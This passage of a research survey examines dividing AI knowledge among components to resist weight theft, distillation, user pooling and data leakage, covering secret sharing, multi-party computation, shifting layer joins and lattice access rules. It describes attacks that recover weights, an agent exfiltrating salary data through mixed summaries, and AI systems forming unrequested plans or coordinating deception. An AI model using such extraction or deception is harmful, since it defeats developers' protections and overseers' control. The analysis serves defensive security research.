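# Dividing knowledge among AI systems so that none holds everything: what it protects against and what it does not

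## The proposal and the threats it is meant to meet

A general-purpose AI model keeps everything its developer has paid for in one place. Some researchers propose a *partition*, which deliberately divides knowledge or capability among several AI systems, or among separable parts of one, so that anyone who copies, steals or misuses one part (a *component*) gets only what that part contains. Suppose a developer has a model that is strong in biology, programming and law. A law firm that rents the model doesn't need its knowledge of virology, and a rival who wants a good programming model doesn't need its legal knowledge. The developer could serve this one system to everybody or offer three systems, each strong in one subject. The right choice depends on which threats the developer fears, because a division that protects against one may do nothing about another.

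A leading model is trained on multi-trillion-word collections of text and other data scraped from the internet, human-written examples, ratings of competing answers, and text generated by other AI models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Training turns this material into *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Toner, who heads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, said the file of weights for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it difficult but not impossible to smuggle out. Anyone who has the file can run, alter and build on the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. An ordinary file of weights has no separate sections for virology and contract law, so the developer cannot simply cut it in three.

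Customers send requests and receive answers through an *interface*, usually a web page or a connection for other programs (an API), and have no direct access to the weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, points out that the interface determines how much an outsider can observe: the text of the answer, the time it took, and on some services the probabilities that the model assigned to candidate words. A customer may not know whether the service uses one model or several.

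A model's answers are valuable to other developers because they can train their own models on them. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, a company distilling its own teacher can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, while outsiders often have only the outputs. Outsiders especially want the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide it, and copiers try to get the model to reveal it.

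### Four ways to divide

The simplest partition is three separate models. The developer sorts the training data by subject and trains each model on general text plus one speciality. This is a form of *data filtering*: the law model has no virology in its weights because its training data contained none. All three models have English, arithmetic and common sense, and the developer still holds all three. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models a "gold standard" for controlling who can use what, but point out that each *capability profile*, the set of capabilities switched on for a given user or deployment, needs its own training run. Three specialities already allow eight profiles, including the one with none and the one with all. A biotechnology firm that wants to use biology and programming together may get poor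 results from two models that each cover only one. A cheaper variant is to train one general model, copy it, and train each copy further on one speciality, though the developer still has to keep every copy running.

Removable modules divide knowledge within a single model. Most of the network learns general material, each small added module learns one speciality, and the operator leaves out the modules a given user should not have. Whoever runs the full model still holds everything, while someone using it through an interface gets only the modules the operator allows. The developer could also hand over a copy of the weights with the virology module deleted. That copy would lack the virology knowledge only to the extent that training had kept it in that module.

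A developer can also split the model's numbers instead of dividing its knowledge by subject. *Secret sharing* breaks a piece of data into shares, such that fewer than a set number of them reveal nothing about it. Suppose two machines are to hold a weight of 37 between them, counting from 0 to 99 and wrapping round. The developer draws a random number, say 81, for one machine and gives the other 56, because 81 + 56 = 137, which wraps to 37. Either share alone fits every possible weight equally well. The machines can still calculate with their shares. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each doubles its own share, getting 62 and 12 after wrapping, and these add up to 74, which is 2 × 37. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires extra exchanges between the machines, as do many other steps in a neural network. *Multi-party computation* is the general method for doing all this, and it lets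 the machines run the model together without any of them holding the whole.

The method is slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports delays roughly 50 to 200 times those of ordinary use, for models that normally answer in milliseconds, and this excludes the time machines spend waiting for one another. For this reason, Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, would split only a thin controlling layer of a decentralised AI network into secret shares.

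In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) seek a method with less overhead than secret sharing. They consider a large group of strangers who train and run a model together, each holding a consecutive block of its layers. Each block consists of real weights, not noise, and a patient participant could leave and rejoin under new names until he had collected every block. To guard against this, neighbouring participants keep changing the join between their blocks. If one block ends by multiplying by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U, the neighbours pick a random invertible matrix T, replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and delete T. The model as a whole behaves as before, since VT · T⁻¹U = VU, but neighbouring blocks no longer fit together if one was saved before a change and the other after it. In tests on two small language models,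 changing the join every 30 seconds added 3% to response time.

The remaining kind of partition divides what the systems are told and leaves their weights unchanged. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as file access, e-mail or a browser. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes what it takes to be a typical company arrangement, in which a person starts a task and an orchestrating agent hands pieces of it to sub-agents. The things to protect include confidential documents and customer records. All the agents may run on identical weights, but one might read the payroll while another reads a supplier's contract. Each holds its own documents during the task, and the orchestrator holds whatever they pass to it.

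Teaching or forcing a model to refuse certain requests differs from all of these because it leaves the model's knowledge intact. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, for instance, describes Anthropic's public model Fable 5 as the company's Mythos model with safeguards added.

### Five threats

Someone who copies a model through its answers needs only an account. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to calling this "theft" because the distiller breaks into nothing and the teacher remains a black box. Toner likewise told the senators that distillation cannot take a whole model. It lets a competitor speed up or skip some phases of building its own, and American companies have reported such campaigns on a large scale. Copiers often want specific abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical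 and scientific reasoning, programming with tools, the handling of images and diagrams, and general reasoning, and notes that the choice may depend on what the copier means to build. A copier who wants programming from the developer with three models has no interest in the law or the biology, so "only a part" may be all he wants.

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or an employee with access. The thief gets everything in the file, including abilities that safeguards at the interface would have blocked, and can work on it undisturbed. This is why Toner puts weights at the top of the list of things a developer has to guard. Theft and copying overlap slightly, since Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that steals proprietary weights through the interface, but for most purposes they require different access and give the attacker different things.

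Misuse starts from access the developer has permitted. Roland and colleagues illustrate what they call the dual-use dilemma with the knowledge needed to make vaccines, which overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A developer who offers the ability to everyone gives some of them the means to make weapons, but withdrawing it means losing the vaccines. A partition offers a way out by making the dangerous part a *withheld capability*, one that a given component or user is not supposed to have. A user may still recover that capability from parts that were each permitted (*reassembly*), say by asking the biology model for one step and the programming model for the next. Two customers with different profiles may also combine what each can obtain (*pooling*), and the developer might have no complaint about either account taken alone.

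Leakage concerns facts, whereas the threats above mostly concern abilities. *Bounded Agents* assumes an attacker who has taken over one participant in the chain, perhaps a sub-agent or a tool, but an attacker may not need to take over any participant. In an example from *ChainCaps* (2026), an agent is allowed to show salary data to its user but not to send it anywhere. The agent writes a summary that mixes the salaries with public news, then tries to send the summary to an outside address. Each step looks reasonable by itself. *ChainCaps* attaches to every value a list of the places it may still go, and lets a mixture go only where all its ingredients may go. The user can therefore read the summary, but the agent cannot send it to the outside address.

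The last threat comes from the AI system itself rather than from an outsider. A system that combines the full range of knowledge and skill might form plans nobody asked for and have the means to carry them out. On this view, the developer should worry about what the system can access, including what it can obtain from the other components.

Security researchers normally consider one adversary and assume there are no others. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers applying cryptography to AI services assume a prying provider, those studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) assume a malicious user and an honest provider, and those studying model stealing treat the provider as the victim. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying, explicitly claims no protection against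 stolen weights or disloyal insiders. Anyone assessing a partition likewise has to ask a different question for each threat.

| Threat | What the adversary can reach | What to ask of a partition |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through answers | Whatever comes back through the interface | How much can a student learn from one component, or from each in turn? |
| Theft of weights | Files and machines inside the developer's systems | What can a thief run with the files from one place? |
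| Misuse by one user or several | One capability profile, or several that users pool | Can permitted answers add up to a withheld capability? |
| Leakage of confidential facts | One agent or tool, or the material agents read | Which facts can get out through a chain of permitted steps? |
| An AI system gaining the full range of capability | Its own weights and memory, and the other components | What can a component learn, keep or obtain from the rest? |

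### Drexler's specialists

The idea goes back at least to about 1990, when K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on molecular nanotechnology, outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky suggested writing them up, and the write-up came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute a quarter of a century later.

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumes that AI systems can rapidly improve AI systems, that nobody understands what is inside them, and that people will use them anyway because the commercial and military pressure is too strong. He also assumes that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent agent, meaning a system far more capable than people that pursues its own goals in the world. He asks what people could safely do with such technology in the meantime.

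Drexler's answer rests on a distinction between the capacity to learn and the possession of knowledge. An infant can learn any language and knows none. So let the AI system build another AI system, and score the product on two counts: it must still learn well when someone teaches it, and it must be as small as possible. In the report's notation:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

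MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest full specification of a system. In this report, "distillation" means shrinking a system in this sense, not training a student model on a teacher model's answers. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so a system under pressure to be small will lack it. The system can't work the vocabulary out for itself either, because no amount of cleverness produces a Chinese dictionary from first principles. The same is true of history and most of the biosciences. The result is a very able learner with almost no knowledge.

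The operators then give each copy of the learner an audited course in one speciality and nothing else, which Drexler calls "knowledge metering". They can also return each specialist to a saved state after every task so that it does not accumulate facts from one job to the next.

Specialists this narrow are not much use alone, so Drexler combines them. The report's worked example is an engineering system. One component talks and sketches with the customer. It knows the customer's language but does none of the engineering. Another turns the request into a formal, essentially physical description, which other components use to generate and test designs. A curator stores good designs in a catalogue, which gives the system a memory confined to engineering.

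Drexler acknowledges that a component may infer what nobody told it, and that for everyday knowledge of the world the reach of such inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Worse, safe specialists could together form a system with effectively unconstrained capabilities, which is the earliest form of the reassembly problem. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the report, it called the range of safe applications an open question. Developers also took a different approach. Today's leading models got their general ability from those multi-trillion-word collections, so they acquired ability and knowledge together, and a developer who wants to separate the two cannot start from a system that has the ability without the knowledge.

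In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general intelligence need not come as one agent. It could come as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and one of these services would be developing new ones. Drexler lists the controls from 2015 again and gives the clearest statement of the argument behind them: "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have". This holds even if nobody can read the messages that components exchange. Drexler also argues that AI systems with different knowledge, histories and roles should find it harder to coordinate a deception, particularly when a single dissenting critic can expose it.

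The 2019 report, though, gives only qualified support to keeping AI systems ignorant. Drexler points out that a first-rate translation system would need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, and would still only translate. The best divisions among specialised modules that share such work will probably be soft ones, chosen for efficiency and not to restrict what any part can do. Drexler also wants developers to build structure up from components, which is the opposite of cutting one finished model in three. Both reports consist of argument and contain no experiments.

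Drexler wanted these limits to protect against powerful agents by producing problem-solvers that lack the information, memory or breadth to plan and act in the world on their own account. Protecting anyone's investment was not the aim, so a brilliant theorem-prover that knows nothing of politics or geophysics meets Drexler's standard even if a rival copies all of its skill. Long and colleagues want their model to be usable only through the group that trained it, so that the contributors can charge for access and recover their costs. Their division would achieve this while leaving the assembled model with all of its knowledge and able to answer anyone who paid.

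## Theory: what a thief or copier gains from one part

A thief who breaks into a machine running a specialist model gets a working specialist. If the machine instead stores one share of a secret, he gets a number from which he can learn nothing about the secret, however long he studies it.

The best-known way to make such shares, published by Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial. As *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes it, the secret is the polynomial's constant term, and each machine receives the polynomial's value at one point. If the polynomial has degree t, any t + 1 machines can recover the secret. The simplest useful case is a straight line (t = 1), which two points determine.

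Suppose the secret is 7 and arithmetic is modulo 11, so the only numbers are 0 to 10 and 11 wraps round to 0. The developer draws a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The line's value is 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, which wraps to 2, and 16 at x = 3, which wraps to 5. Three machines receive 10, 2 and 5 as their shares, one each. No machine receives the value at x = 0, which is the secret.

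Any two machines can work it out. The first two hold 10 and 2, so the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third hold 10 and 5, two steps apart, so twice the slope is 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, and the slope is again 3.

Suppose a thief has only one share, the 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If the secret were 1, the slope would have to be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the developer drew the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

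In the earlier example with the weight of 37, both machines had to contribute. Here, if one of the three machines breaks down, the other two can still recover the secret, but a thief also has to break into only two machines instead of three.

### Running a model on shares

Storing a model's weights in shares takes few resources. A developer could combine the shares only to run the model, but the machine running it would then hold the whole model, and a thief would target that machine. Multi-party computation removes this weak point by never combining the weights, but it makes multiplication harder.

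A second secret, 2, is hidden in the line 2 + 5x, which gives the shares 7, 1 and 6. If each machine multiplies its two shares, the results are 4, 2 and 8 after wrapping. These lie on the curve 3 + 8x + 4x², whose constant term, 3, is the right answer because 7 × 2 = 14 wraps to 3. But this curve is a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so all three machines are now needed to recover the product. After another multiplication, even three would be too few. So the machines have to exchange messages after each multiplication of hidden numbers to get the result back onto a straight line.

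*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. In ordinary use, multiplying large matrices takes most of the computing time. Under multi-party computation, most of the time goes to the steps between those multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, which require comparisons and several rounds of messages.

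*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes one of the faster methods for these steps. To compare a hidden number x with a threshold, two machines add a random mask r, of which each knows only a share, and reveal x + r to each other. They then finish the comparison with keys prepared in advance. They can never reuse a mask, because subtracting two values revealed with the same mask would give the difference between the hidden numbers, so every run needs new keys. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights and an input of 64 tokens (word fragments), one run took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes of keys.

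That measurement came from two graphics cards in one laboratory. For a much smaller model, Ma and colleagues measured 3 seconds and projected 23 seconds over a long-distance network. Their problem was also easier than the developer's because their default setting treats the weights as public and hides only the user's prompt. Hiding the weights as well makes the matrix multiplications require more work.

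The largest model that Das and colleagues found running under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, while leading commercial models have more than a trillion. They project that a model with about 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours to produce each token under this protection. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems they checked, only one had published results that could be compared directly, so rankings of these methods by speed are not very reliable. Most of the systems also assume that every machine follows the protocol and at worst reads the data that passes through it, which a developer worried about theft may not want to assume.

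### Shares and specialists

A developer builds a law model to be useful on its own, so dividing knowledge by subject limits what a thief gets from one break-in but doesn't make it worthless. To see how much this differs from sharing, suppose a developer has three stores, and a thief has a 10% chance of getting into each, independently of the others.

| What the stores hold | Chance that the thief gets something usable | Chance that he gets everything |
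|---|---|---|
| One complete model, in one store | 10% | 10% |
| Three specialists, one in each store | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Shares of one model, any two sufficient | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Shares of one model, all three necessary | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Keeping the specialists separate makes losing everything rare, but it makes losing something nearly three times as likely. If the specialists are worth $2 million, $3 million and $5 million, the average loss is $1 million whether or not they are separated. The chance of losing the virology model is also still 10%, since it sits in a single store. A developer who mainly fears that loss gains nothing from the division except knowing which store to guard best.

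Shares reduce both chances but require the extra computing just described. The figures in the table assume that the stores are independent. If one administrator's password opens all three, every figure goes back to 10%.

### Goertzel's protected controller

Goertzel wants a network that combines the useful features of both arrangements. Most of it would run at ordinary speed on ordinary machines, but no piece that someone could take would be dangerous. He works on SingularityNET, a project to run AI across a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. Such an open network is easy to copy. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune away its defensive training, and he worries that someone could similarly replace the beneficial goals in a copied piece of his own network.

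His 2026 proposal begins by defining what such a person could get. Take an adversary with a given budget and a given amount of time. He might collect snapshots of the network's knowledge, public code, a group of its machines, or an imitation trained on its outputs. The network's *extractable capability* is how well the best thing he could assemble and run would perform on dangerous tasks. Goertzel then supposes a threshold θ, the level at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe, and requires that

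extractable capability < θ < capability of the whole network.

The definition counts distillation as a form of extraction, so keeping its files safe is not enough for a network to pass. The definition is hard to apply because nobody has measured θ, and because a network that passes against an adversary with $10 million may fail against one with $100 million.

For the condition to hold, the network must have some ability that its pieces lack. Goertzel expects to find it in *inference control*. His system, Hyperon, reasons partly by explicit logic. A logic engine has a great many valid next steps, nearly all of them useless, and the controller picks which one to take. No one knows how to write good rules for this choice, so the system has to learn them. It reasons slowly and badly at first, records which choices worked, and uses those patterns to guide the next round. It can then merge patterns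 learned in biology with patterns from finance or engineering. Goertzel argues that the merged controller will be better than one learned in any single field, so a thief with only the biology machines would have a poorer reasoner.

He raises the objection that the thief could copy the merged controller, and proposes keeping it only as secret shares spread over many machines. When the system needs a decision, these machines run the controller by multi-party computation and reveal one narrow instruction, such as sending a sub-question to a certain machine, giving a source less weight, or refusing the task. No machine ever has the controller in readable form. The rest of the reasoning, which uses public rules and each machine's own data, runs normally, which limits the extra computation.

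The set of machines that can activate the controller would depend on the task. A question that draws on biological, chemical, security and ethical knowledge might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each field, along with independent validators and a governance group, while a harmless question might not need such a group.

Goertzel also proposes a test for whether a piece of reasoning depends on many participants, since a hundred machines can appear in a log when only one of them mattered. Reasoning has "essential laterality" of at least k if removing any group of fewer than k essential participants makes the system unlikely to reach the same conclusion.

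Read literally, the test for k = 2 requires the reasoning to fail whenever any one essential participant is missing. The reasoning would then presumably also fail when two or five are missing, so raising k above 2 adds nothing. One machine going offline would also stop the work. The line 7 + 3x is more practical because any one machine can drop out, yet no machine can do anything alone. A test modelled on it would check whether any group smaller than k can reach the conclusion by itself. The threshold for activating the controller already works this way.

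Goertzel argues that this protection need not reduce ability much, because a designer can choose, from all the ways of organising the system that perform within some small margin ε of the best achievable, the one that is hardest to copy. The loss is then at most ε by construction. Goertzel gives reasons to be optimistic that some strategy this close to the best depends on many participants at once, but does not demonstrate it.

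Goertzel acknowledges that multi-party computation does nothing against an adversary who watches the network for a long time and trains an imitation of its controller. He would make imitation harder by letting the controller depend on constantly changing information, such as which machines are available and how reliable they have lately been, and by limiting and monitoring queries. An exact copy should then become outdated, but a copy need not be exact to be dangerous, as long as it exceeds θ.

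An authorised group can still misuse the system, because the cryptography verifies only who is making a request. If registering new participants is easy, one person can create enough fake ones to form a quorum, so the protection depends on a reliable system of identities and reputations. A single debugging log that records the controller in readable form would also undo the protection. A new network doesn't yet have this protection, because it hasn't accumulated the shared experience that is supposed to distinguish it from its parts.

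Goertzel reports no test of this design. The layer it would protect is also at an early stage. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an agent that his team has built for ordinary users to talk to, which runs without sophisticated inference control. Some evidence suggests that multi-party computation can involve more than a handful of participants. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports running neural networks among 11 to 63 parties, using eleven cloud servers and simulated network delays. Doing this on a worldwide network whose members come and go would be much harder.

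### Blocks that stop fitting together

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Long and colleagues presented a scheme in which the joins between a model's blocks change. The scheme is faster than secret sharing but lacks its guarantees. Several of the scheme's designers work at Pluralis, a laboratory that organises open training runs among many participants.

The attacker in the threat model has a small fraction of the machines and uses false identities, while most participants are honest. The protocol assigns machines to blocks at random. Everything except the complete set of weights may be public, including the code and the training data.

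Say the model has 20 blocks, with 10 copies of each running, and the attacker owns one in a thousand of the machines. Over 10,000 changes, about three and a half days at one every 30 seconds, he is practically certain to have held every block at some point. If the joins never changed, he would then have the model. With changing joins, he can convert a block across a single change, because as a participant he sees the random matrix used for it. Long and colleagues conclude that he needs all 20 blocks within three consecutive changes. For an attacker with a fraction p of the machines, R copies of each of S blocks, and T changes, they put his chance at roughly

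(T − 2) × (3pR)^S,

which here comes to about 3 in 10²⁷.

That figure is probably far too reassuring for a finished model. Suppose the attacker holds the same block twice, several days apart. Training no longer alters its contents, so the two versions differ only by the random matrices that have built up in between. He can solve for these much as division finds an unknown factor, and then convert the block from its form on one date to its form on the other. He would then need to catch each neighbouring pair of blocks together at some point, rather than all 20 at once. Long and colleagues give a formula for that easier task, for simpler networks whose blocks an attacker can join pair by pair. With the same numbers, it gives him a 99.7% chance.

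Both calculations assume that the protocol reassigns all the machines at every change. Long and colleagues would keep each machine in its place and make newcomers wait, which would slow an attacker considerably. The protection would then come largely from these rules about joining, more than from the algebra.

They tested a different attack, in which an imaginary thief had every block of a Llama model with a billion parameters, each saved at a different time, and fine-tuned the mismatched whole. Before fine-tuning, it predicted text about as badly as an untrained network. Bringing it to a reasonable standard took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch, and a stricter standard took about 80%. So for a model that cost $100 million in computing, a complete but mismatched set of blocks might save the thief $20 million to $40 million, while a single secret share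 would save him nothing.

Long and colleagues also found that an attacker who can get identical data to pass through a join at two different times can compare the results, solve for the accumulated change, and rebuild the model with almost no effort. They argue that the network could catch him by checking whether each block's outputs look normal, but they report no experiment on this. Das and colleagues note that recent attacks have recovered weights from other lightweight systems, which relied on shuffling without cryptography to hide them.

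The changing joins add little overhead. Besides the 3% increase in response time, they added about 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use, and training took 1.6% longer. After 10,000 changes, the model's predictions were almost identical to the original's. All these results come from simulations on a single machine. Dividing a model among distant participants does work in practice, since Pluralis researchers have trained one with 7.5 billion parameters in a public run, but the changing joins have not yet been tested on real networks or against real attackers.

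Long and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can inspect the weights for signs of danger if nobody can assemble them, and that a harmful service run this way becomes hard to shut down.

### What a copier pays

None of these methods hinders someone who pays for answers and trains a student model on them. Long and colleagues exclude this kind of copying from the problem they study. Zhou and colleagues note that an outsider learns only what comes through the interface. Dividing the knowledge behind that interface therefore affects the copier only if it changes the answers.

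In this example with invented prices, a copier would have to spend $2 million, $3 million and $5 million on queries and training to reproduce a developer's three domains. If the developer offers each domain at a separate address, or endpoint, the copier also spends $0.2 million per endpoint on opening accounts and adapting his software. He bears these costs only for the domains he can reach.

| How the developer offers the three domains | Calculation ($ million) | Copier's bill | What he can copy |
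|---|---|---|---|
| One model behind one interface | 2 + 3 + 5 | $10 million | All three |
| Three components, or thirty, behind one interface | 2 + 3 + 5 | $10 million | All three |
| Three separate endpoints | 2 + 3 + 5 + (3 × 0.2) | $10.6 million | All three |
| The $5 million domain never exposed, the others behind one interface | 2 + 3 | $5 million | Two |

If all the components sit behind a single interface, their number does not affect the copier's cost. The copier sends a legal question and gets a legal answer, and can train a student model on it regardless of which component produced it. Separate endpoints raise the copier's total bill by 6%. Doubling the bill would take fifty endpoints, which honest customers would also have to deal with. A copier who wants only the $3 million domain would pay $3.2 million.

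The simple sum may overstate the copier's cost in every row where it takes more than one domain, because a student that has learned one domain may cost less to train on the next. Separate endpoints can also withhold answers that combine domains, which the table leaves out. If the biology and programming components never consult each other, no endpoint offers answers that need both skills together, so the copier cannot collect examples of them and customers cannot buy them.

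To deny the copier a whole domain, the developer has to reserve the component for that domain for its own staff, or at least keep it from influencing any answer outsiders see. Hiding it behind another component isn't enough. If the public law model can query a private virology model and use the output in its answers, a copier can extract the virology by questioning the law model. But a component kept private in this way brings in no money from customers, and for a domain that was expensive to develop, this may be a far larger sacrifice than any security measure.

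The developer can also try to make each domain more expensive to copy, for instance by hiding reasoning traces. If that doubled the cost of copying each domain, the total cost would rise from $10 million to $20 million without any partition.

Theft depends on where the weights are stored, while distillation depends on which answers outsiders can get, so a partition can protect against one without protecting against the other. A model held as secret shares but open to every customer would be extremely hard to steal, yet in this illustration anyone with $10 million could copy it by distillation. A specialist model that never answers outsiders gives a distiller nothing to train on, but a thief who reaches its server can steal the whole model in one file.

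## Theory: what users can recover by pooling their access

A developer might let a hospital use a model's knowledge of biology but not of computer attacks, and let a security firm do the reverse. If the hospital and the firm forward each other's questions and send back the answers, each can use both kinds of knowledge without stealing the model's weights or training a copy.

### Older rules for dividing access

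Computer scientists have faced this problem with military files and company records. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning wrote that a secure system must stop users from reading a forbidden file and from getting its contents by working with people who are allowed to read it. Denning's method gives every file and user a label. In one example, the labels are made up of the categories medical, financial and criminal. A report that draws on medical and financial records is labeled with both categories, so the system releases it only to users whose labels include both.

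Such labels form a *lattice*. Any two of them have a smallest label that includes both, called their *join*, and a largest label that both include, called their *meet*. The join of "medical, financial" and "financial, criminal" is "medical, financial, criminal", and their meet is "financial".

The system has to track more than copying. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if a secret number a is 0. Anyone who later sees b learns whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. And no matter how carefully the system tracks information inside the computer, it can't track what users tell each other in person.

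Connecting two secure systems can create a leak that neither had. One strict standard, *non-interference*, requires that nothing privileged users do affects what other users see. McCullough found in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that security of this kind can fail when systems are combined. For example, two machines might handle secret messages. Each sends secret filler messages at random and publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Because of the filler, the announcement doesn't reveal whether anyone has sent the machine a real message. When the machines are connected, each sends its messages to the other. Both count every message that passes between them, so their announcements agree until someone outside sends a secret message to one of them. An observer who hears "odd" from one machine and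 "even" from the other knows that this has happened.

The leak depends on messages travelling in both directions, as they usually do between AI agents. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference still holds when systems are connected without such feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a different standard, "restrictiveness", that still holds when systems are connected. But Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that two programs can each meet the standard behind several practical tools and still be insecure when they run side by side.

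Financial firms divide access by what a person has already seen, a rule that Brewer and Nash formalised in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Suppose a firm holds the confidential plans of Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of the three files first. Once she opens either oil company's file, she may not open the other's, because the two companies compete, but she may still open the bank's.

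Brewer and Nash noticed that two analysts could get round this. If one has access to Oil Company A and the bank, and the other to Oil Company B and the bank, the first can copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, where the second can read them. So Brewer and Nash also forbid anyone who can read one company's confidential material to write in another company's file. Because each analyst may open only one competitor's file, a firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five choose Oil Company A, none of them may open Oil Company B's file.

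A developer could apply the same rule to an AI service, so that a customer who uses its biology knowledge loses access to its computer security knowledge, and vice versa. This would restrain a customer with one account but not two customers who talk to each other, because the system assumes that users know only what they have opened on the computer. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes the aim as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants, which is a more modest goal than preventing anyone from combining two facts.

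Brewer and Nash let analysts see disguised data about every company, provided there is enough of it that nobody can work out which company an item came from. They set aside how to ensure this, which database designers call the inference problem. For example, a payroll database might refuse to reveal any individual's salary but give totals for groups. One clerk asks for the total pay of a department of ten and gets $820,000. Another asks for the total of the nine who are not the director and gets $690,000. Each answer is permitted and harmless on its own, but if the clerks pool them, they can subtract one from the other and learn that the director earns $130,000.

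### Meets and joins of capability profiles

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) apply the lattice to a single language model whose customers have different permissions. They first retrain the model to have many dials, each controlling one weight matrix that is split into an ordered series of pieces. Level r keeps the first r pieces and drops the rest, so lowering a dial only removes pieces. A capability profile is a setting for every dial, and the service applies the customer's profile when a request arrives. Adding a customer with new restrictions requires searching for suitable settings but no retraining.

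One profile is below another if every one of its dials is at the same level or lower. Take a model with three dials that go up to 10, and suppose that these settings remove biology and cybersecurity:

- without biology: (4, 6, 10)
- without cybersecurity: (10, 8, 3)

Neither profile is below the other, because each is lower than the other on some dial. Their meet takes the lower level of every dial, which gives (4, 6, 3), and represents one user under both restrictions. Their join takes the higher level, which gives (10, 8, 10), and represents two users who share their outputs. The join is just short of the full model because both profiles turn down the middle dial. If no dial were turned down in both profiles, the join would be the full model.

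In terms of subjects, let user A lack biology, user B lack cybersecurity and user C lack both.

| Who is asking | What they lack |
|---|---|
| A alone | Biology |
| B alone | Cybersecurity |
| One user under A's and B's restrictions | Both |
| A and B together | Nothing |
| A and C together | Biology |
| B and C together | Cybersecurity |

Users who pool their access lack only the knowledge that every member of the group lacks. The developer can therefore keep virology from a group only by keeping it from everyone who might join. If one customer out of 10,000 has access to virology and relays answers to the rest, the restriction on the other 9,999 is useless while that customer's account stays open. One person can also pool access by opening two accounts with different profiles.

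Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group does at least as well in each subject as its best member, because members can send each question to whoever can answer it. They conclude that a developer who wants to withhold a subject from a group must test the model at the join of the members' profiles, since passing the test at each member's own profile does not guarantee passing it at the join.

The test at the join is a sensible precaution, but the theorem sets only a minimum for what a group can do, not a maximum. Two customers can't run the joined model, because they see only the answers given under their own profiles. However, they can break a problem into parts, try each part several times and add their own knowledge, none of which a single run of the joined model would include.

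### Why restrictions add up for security and not for usefulness

The developer wants to withhold both biology and cybersecurity from some customers by combining two restrictions it has already tested. Vanagas and colleagues show that this is fairly safe with respect to the withheld subjects. If restricting a subject further never makes the model more accurate, as they assume, a user under both restrictions does no better at biology than a user under the biology restriction alone. If the combination instead restores up to 2 percentage points of accuracy, the protection weakens by at most that amount.

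Usefulness is different because a model can lose a lot of its confidence in an answer before the answer changes. Suppose the model picks the option with the highest score, and on a history question the right option leads by 1.0. The biology restriction alone reduces that lead by 0.6, and so does the cybersecurity restriction alone. In either case the lead is still 0.4, and the model answers correctly. Together the restrictions reduce the lead by 1.2, to −0.2, and the model gives the wrong answer.

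If every history question were like this, each restriction would pass its test with no loss, but the two combined would make every answer wrong. So no formula can give a limit on the combined damage using only the damage each restriction does alone. On a dangerous question, the same arithmetic helps the developer. Once the biology restriction has pushed the margin below zero, the second restriction lowers it further and the answer stays wrong.

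In practice, a developer therefore has to test every combination it sells. If customers can have any mixture of eight restrictions, there are 256 combinations, and a developer that tested only the eight restrictions separately would learn little about how useful the other 248 combinations are.

### Tests on two small models

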